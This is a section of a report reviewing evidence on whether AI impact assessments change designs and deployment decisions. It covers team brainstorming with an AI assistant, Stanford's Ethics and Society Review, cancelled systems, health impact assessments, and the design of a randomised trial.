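Assessors often work in teams. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) studied this teamwork in ten workshops with 54 people. Some teams assessed a chatbot companion and others a medical system that helps allocate kidneys. Half of the teams had an AI assistant that gave hints on request, grouped their notes and looked up past incidents.

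With the assistant, the chatbot teams produced 48% more entries, but that figure includes benefits and mitigations as well as risks. They listed 20% more risks (96 against 80) and more than twice as many benefits. The kidney teams listed 46 risks with the assistant and 42 without. The comparisons are small, with three chatbot teams on each side and two kidney teams, so one talkative group could account for much of the difference.

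Outside raters who worked in law or engineering found the risks identified for the chatbot more plausible and more severe when the team had used the assistant. They saw much less improvement for the kidney system, where specialist knowledge matters more. The risks people thought of themselves more often concerned society and the long term, while the assistant mostly suggested model failures. People who used the assistant under time pressure became less critical of its suggestions.

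The assistant also made members of the chatbot teams that used it less anxious about the system and more comfortable recommending it to a friend. They had listed more mitigations, which might justify some of this confidence, but the effect is still worrying because nobody had carried any of them out.

*RiskLens* (2026) describes four other tools that suggest possible harms for developers to consider. AHA! uses a language model to write examples of how failures could affect particular groups, and ExploreGen generates possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the EU AI Act's risk categories. BLIP summarises online articles about the undesirable effects of technology, while Farsight finds reports of past incidents involving technology similar to what the developer is building. Govers and colleagues reviewed eight tools of this kind and found that all were designed for individuals rather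 than for teams that have to reach a shared view.

Paper templates can also prompt reflection, but the evidence for them is weaker. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact of Their Work* (2024) describes a template designed with 25 industry researchers and 16 assessment experts. Fifteen research interns tried it on their own projects for a week, spending an average of 81 minutes on it. Twelve agreed that it had convinced them, or convinced them further, to consider the harm their work might do. One had assumed that a tool for blind people could have no bad effects, but then found some and planned to change the design.

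All 15 participants would recommend the template to others, but only seven said they would use it again. Many found it too long. One would use it again if the team were going to discuss the answers in a meeting. Similarly, one of the experts had seen assessments improve greatly once researchers knew that managers and executives would read them. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether spending 81 minutes writing without the template would have worked as well.

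### Changing the design

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which is attached to research grants, is the best-documented attempt to make noticing risks lead to design changes. Applicants write a page or more about the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. The funding programme picks the proposals it likes, and at least two academics from different fields review each statement. The programme still decides who gets a grant, but it releases no money until the review is complete.

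*ESR* (2021) reports on the first year, when the panel reviewed 41 grants. The panel asked for a further response on all six large grants and on ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported all 41. On 26 of the small projects, it raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned.

In a survey answered by researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects, 58% said the review had influenced their design, but when the evaluators interviewed 16 researchers, only four could name something specific they had changed. One of the four was reconsidering their whole project, which was about well-being in buildings, to put privacy first. Six others were at an early stage and expected the review to affect their work later. One researcher said the panel's advice had come too late because the team had already collected its data.

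The evaluators acknowledge that they didn't know what the researchers would have done without the review. Some researchers had applied to this programme because it included a review, so they may have been unusually receptive to it.

The changes also varied in how much they would protect people. A team building AI tutors committed to designing them for classrooms with a teacher present, which limits how a school can use the product. A team developing a stress sensor for workplaces recognised that oppressive employers might misuse it. After two rounds of discussion, the team promised that its papers would explain why the privacy features are important. The panel accepted both commitments, although an employer could ignore the papers.

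Still, funders seem to get much less from applicants if they merely ask about risks. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) describes a funder that explicitly asked applicants about risks. Most wrote about minor ones such as laboratory safety, very few mentioned the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. The programmes differed in other ways, but it is plausible that people write more carefully when a panel will question them before they get the money. One Stanford researcher said the team spent two hours thinking of bad uses because "we don't want to be embarrassed".

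The review had covered more than 160 proposals by November 2024, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI. Bias came up in 80% of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%, but these figures don't show how many projects changed their designs. The review had a wider effect in at least one case, in which researchers who wanted to predict whether new chemicals were toxic realised that their tool could help somebody design poisons. They consulted policymakers and industry, found the existing guidance inadequate and asked the review for more help, which led it to develop a framework on the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

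Nahar and colleagues also checked whether noticing had led to action. They wrote to 25 participants two months after the experiment, and nine replied. The six who had seen vivid stories described changes such as recruiting more diverse people for data collection or checking labels more strictly. None of the three who had seen plain stories reported a concrete change to a project. Nine replies are very weak evidence, especially since people who had acted had more reason to answer.

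Applying for a grant is a convenient time for an assessment because researchers want the money and haven't built anything yet. But a benefits office often starts its assessment after it has chosen a supplier. A finance ministry could recreate the Stanford arrangement by withholding a system's budget until the office had answered an outside panel's questions.

### Changing the decision to deploy

Organisations do cancel or restrict these systems, but an assessment is seldom the obvious reason. This table compares seven cases:

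| Case | What happened | What prompted it | Role of assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Check, Amsterdam | City ended the pilot | Poor live results | Earlier assessments had let it go ahead |
| SyRI, Netherlands | Government stopped using it | Court ruling | None had stopped it |
| Police data platform, New Orleans | City let the contract lapse | Press reports | None had stopped it |
| Camera car, San José | City stopped looking for lived-in vehicles | Mainly press reports | Helped suggest road safety as the new aim |
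| Face recognition on Axon's body cameras | Company held back | Advice from its ethics board | The board's review was the main cause |
| Google software in Helsingør's schools | Regulator banned it for about two months | Regulator's order | The town hadn't assessed the risks properly |
| Four AI systems at US Veterans Affairs | Taken out of use or returned to development | Federal deadline | Probably unfinished safeguards, including assessments |

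Axon is the only case here in which a review's findings seem to have changed the decision, and the company overrode the same board three years later. In Helsingør, and probably at Veterans Affairs, the organisation's failure to do the required assessment work gave an outside authority a reason to intervene. This is a benefit of making assessments compulsory, but it disappears once organisations learn to submit a complete form.

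The table probably makes assessments look worse than they are, because it leaves out the bad ideas that teams drop before anyone outside hears of them. Governments could count these by having departments register a system when they first propose it and give a reason if they abandon it.

Assessments may also help by slowing a project down. Young and Kneese suggest treating a slower timetable as valuable in itself, because it leaves time for reflection and negotiation. A delay also gives journalists and residents a chance to object before the organisation depends on the system. However, it leaves people with the old process for longer, and that process may be worse than the new one.

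*AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for rejecting hopeless ideas before spending anything on them, based on 774 examples of AI use, of which 261 involved harm. Its seven charts help a team compare how well a model must perform with how well it is likely to perform. For example, a rough transcript is useful for a voicemail but not for a court case. The paper applies the method to six of its own case studies, which shows that the method can describe a bad idea. Only a trial with real teams would show whether anyone gives up a favourite project because of it.

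### What older kinds of assessment have achieved

Health impact assessments have a longer record. Public health specialists use them to predict how a new road or housing plan will affect people's health, and to recommend changes. Researchers have evaluated hundreds of them, with very different results:

| Assessments studied | Effect on decisions | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 48 in Australia and New Zealand | 65% changed the decision directly | Assessors reported on their own work |
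| 81 in the United States | 37% did | Researchers relied on documents they found online |
| 23 in the United States | 48% did | Researchers chose cases that seemed successful |
| 17 case studies in Europe | None led to a cancellation | Researchers chose cases with potential to have an effect |
| 135 internationally | Little sign that plans took up health issues | Documents may not record every influence |

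The 65% comes from Haigh, Baum and colleagues (2013), in *The effectiveness of health impact assessment in influencing decision-making*. They counted an assessment as directly effective if decision-makers adopted at least one of its recommendations. By this standard, an assessment of the rent model would count as directly effective if the department reworded its letter to tenants as recommended but kept stopping their payments. No respondent reported that an assessment had led decision-makers to revoke or postpone a decision, and about a fifth thought the same changes would have happened anyway. One assessor believed that officials had "buried" an assessment because it made people accountable for their decisions.

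*Effectiveness of Health Impact Assessments* (Dannenberg, 2016) brings together five evaluations, including those from Europe, the United States and Australasia. Researchers found that 30 of 81 assessments (37%) had changed a decision, but this share is probably too low because they could trace the effects of only 50. Cancellations were rare, though assessments contributed to two American proposals not going ahead, one to restrict housing vouchers and one for a waste facility. Assessments tended to be more effective when they came early, involved the decision-makers and made feasible recommendations.

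The international result comes from the Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a literature review that also covers the Australasian study. The two findings could both be accurate, because an assessor who remembers one accepted suggestion can truthfully report success even though a researcher looking for health measures in the final plan may find hardly any.

The review's evidence on environmental assessment is just as mixed. For several years, Dutch ministries had to test draft laws for their environmental effects. The test mostly added information to the notes that accompanied the drafts and did little to improve the laws. In the United States, researchers examined 50 cases in which communities faced an unfair share of pollution, and 33 ended in a remedy such as a clean-up, compensation or a halt to construction. These remedies can't all be attributed to assessment, because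 other research found that regulators paid more attention to communities where campaign groups were active.

*Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008), by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, compares two US departments that had the same legal duty to assess privacy and were both planning to put radio chips in travel documents. Homeland Security examined the risks more seriously than the State Department did. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute this partly to Homeland Security having an expert privacy officer with real standing. The study covers only two departments, and it examines how officials made decisions, not whether travellers ended up with more privacy.

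According to the Scottish Government, the benefit of assessments that researchers report most often is that officials come to understand a subject better. Officials may use that knowledge years later, but they usually learn how to improve a policy and seldom question whether it is the right one. If the same is true of automated decisions, assessments will improve many models but rarely persuade an office to do without one.

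These results probably overstate what an organisation can achieve by assessing its own software. Public health specialists often assess another department's plan and have no stake in it, while a project team assesses its own work. People who live near a planned road can also anticipate its effects and organise against it, whereas people flagged by a model may not know that it exists or who else it flagged.

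Software is easier to change than a motorway. An office can adjust a threshold in an afternoon, so a late finding is still useful. The harm is also easier to measure, because a wrongly stopped payment appears in the office's own records within weeks, whereas a road may take decades to affect people's lungs.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

None of these studies followed the people affected to see whether fewer of them were harmed. Dannenberg notes that researchers rarely do this even for health assessments. The obvious comparison, between organisations that assess their systems and those that don't, could give a badly wrong result.

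Suppose 100 benefits offices of equal size use scoring models, and assessments have no effect. Forty offices are careful and wrongly stop 10 payments per 1,000 applicants. The other 60 are careless and wrongly stop 30. If 30 of the careful offices and 10 of the careless ones carry out assessments, the offices with assessments will average 15 wrongful stops per 1,000 and the rest about 27. The rate is 44% lower in the offices with assessments only because more of them are careful.

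Comparing assessed systems with unassessed ones can also understate the benefit of assessments. Laws require assessments for the riskiest systems, so assessed systems may do more harm than unassessed ones even if every assessment helps. Careful offices also look harder for their own mistakes, so they record more of them.

Studies that look only at systems in use also miss the harm prevented when an assessment leads an organisation to drop a system. Suppose 20 offices each plan to use a model that would wrongly stop 50 payments a year. Because of their assessments, five drop it, while the other 15 use it unchanged. A researcher who looks only at the models in use will find 50 wrongful stops per office, the same as at offices without assessments, and mistakenly conclude that assessments are useless.

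Counting the five offices as harmless would be just as wrong, because their applicants still go through the old process. If officials using that process wrongly stop 40 payments a year at each of these offices, the average across all 20 offices is 47.5, a reduction of 5%. Researchers therefore need to count what happens to all applicants, including those at offices that never launched a model.

### A study that could measure harm

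A government could avoid most of these problems with a randomised trial. For example, it could find 120 benefits offices that are planning similar models and record each plan before anyone assesses it. It would then randomly choose 60 offices to do a thorough assessment, with an outside facilitator and a written reply from the official who decides. The other 60 would do only the legally required checks at first, and get the same help a year later.

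At the end of the year, reviewers would re-examine a random sample of decisions from each office without knowing which group the office was in. The main result would be the share of applicants who wrongly lost a payment or had it delayed. If thorough assessments reduced this share from 3% to 2%, the trial would need about 3,800 files per group, or roughly 64 per office, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The real number would be higher because applicants at the same office are subject to the same rules, so their outcomes are not independent.

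Evictions would be too rare to measure this way. In the rent example, ten of 20,000 tenants lost their homes, so a sample of 3,800 would include about two of them. The researchers would have to measure missed payments instead, and perhaps interview the tenants who missed them.

The researchers should also record which risks each team noticed, what it changed and whether it went ahead. If harm did not fall, they could then tell whether the teams had missed the danger or had noticed it and been overruled. Offices that share a supplier should be in the same group, because otherwise a fix requested by one office could reach offices in the other group through a software update.

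This trial would compare a thorough assessment with a minimal one, which is the most useful comparison where the law already requires some assessment. To test the legal duty itself, researchers would have to compare groups that the law treats differently. Canada's impact levels seem suitable, since a system just above a boundary faces stricter rules than one just below it. But teams can influence their own scores, so the systems on either side of a boundary may also differ in other ways.

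The EU offers a better opportunity to test whether assessments change outcomes. From December 2027, a public employer that introduces high-risk software to shortlist candidates will have to assess its effects on fundamental rights, while a private company that introduces the same product normally won't. Researchers could compare how each kind of employer's treatment of equally qualified candidates changes. They would need to start collecting data before the duty begins, which leaves them about a year.
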